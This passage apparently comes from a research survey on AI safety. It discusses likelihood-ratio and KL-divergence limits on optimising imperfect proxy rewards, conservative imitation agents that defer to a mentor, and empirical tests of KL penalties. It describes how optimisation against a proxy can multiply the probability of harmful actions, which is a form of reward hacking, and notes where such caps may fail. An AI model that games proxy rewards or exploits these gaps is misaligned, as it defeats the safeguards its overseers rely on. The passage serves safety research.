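A likelihood-ratio cap directly limits the probability of a rare disaster, whatever the proxy, but no single cap suits every base policy. To keep the risk to at most one in 10,000, the cap can be 100 if the base policy's risk is one in a million, or 100,000 if it is one in a billion. The designer also has to know the base policy's risk in the current situation. In an unfamiliar situation, a base policy trained to imitate trusted people may give a harmful action a far higher probability than they would, and the cap allows optimisation to multiply that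 higher probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy instead, replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator asks for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading probability over actions it can't rule out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an earlier, similar agent, which judges its prospects by the lowest value across a set of world models and defers to a mentor when the mentor's expected result looks better. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor. Both proposals are computationally intractable in their exact form, and nobody knows how much safety a practical approximation would keep. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, in which case their theorem about fixed objectives would not apply.

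Moderate KL limits have often worked. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty on actions turned a severe loss into a clear improvement on the base policy in the traffic test, and it did the same on a smaller scale for the language model. These results are good evidence for similar systems on similar tasks, so a developer can reasonably start from a coefficient that worked there. They are weak evidence about rare disasters, which barely change an average over test cases. They also don't show that the penalty was the main reason for the success. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far, so the same coefficient may fail with a proxy that makes different errors.
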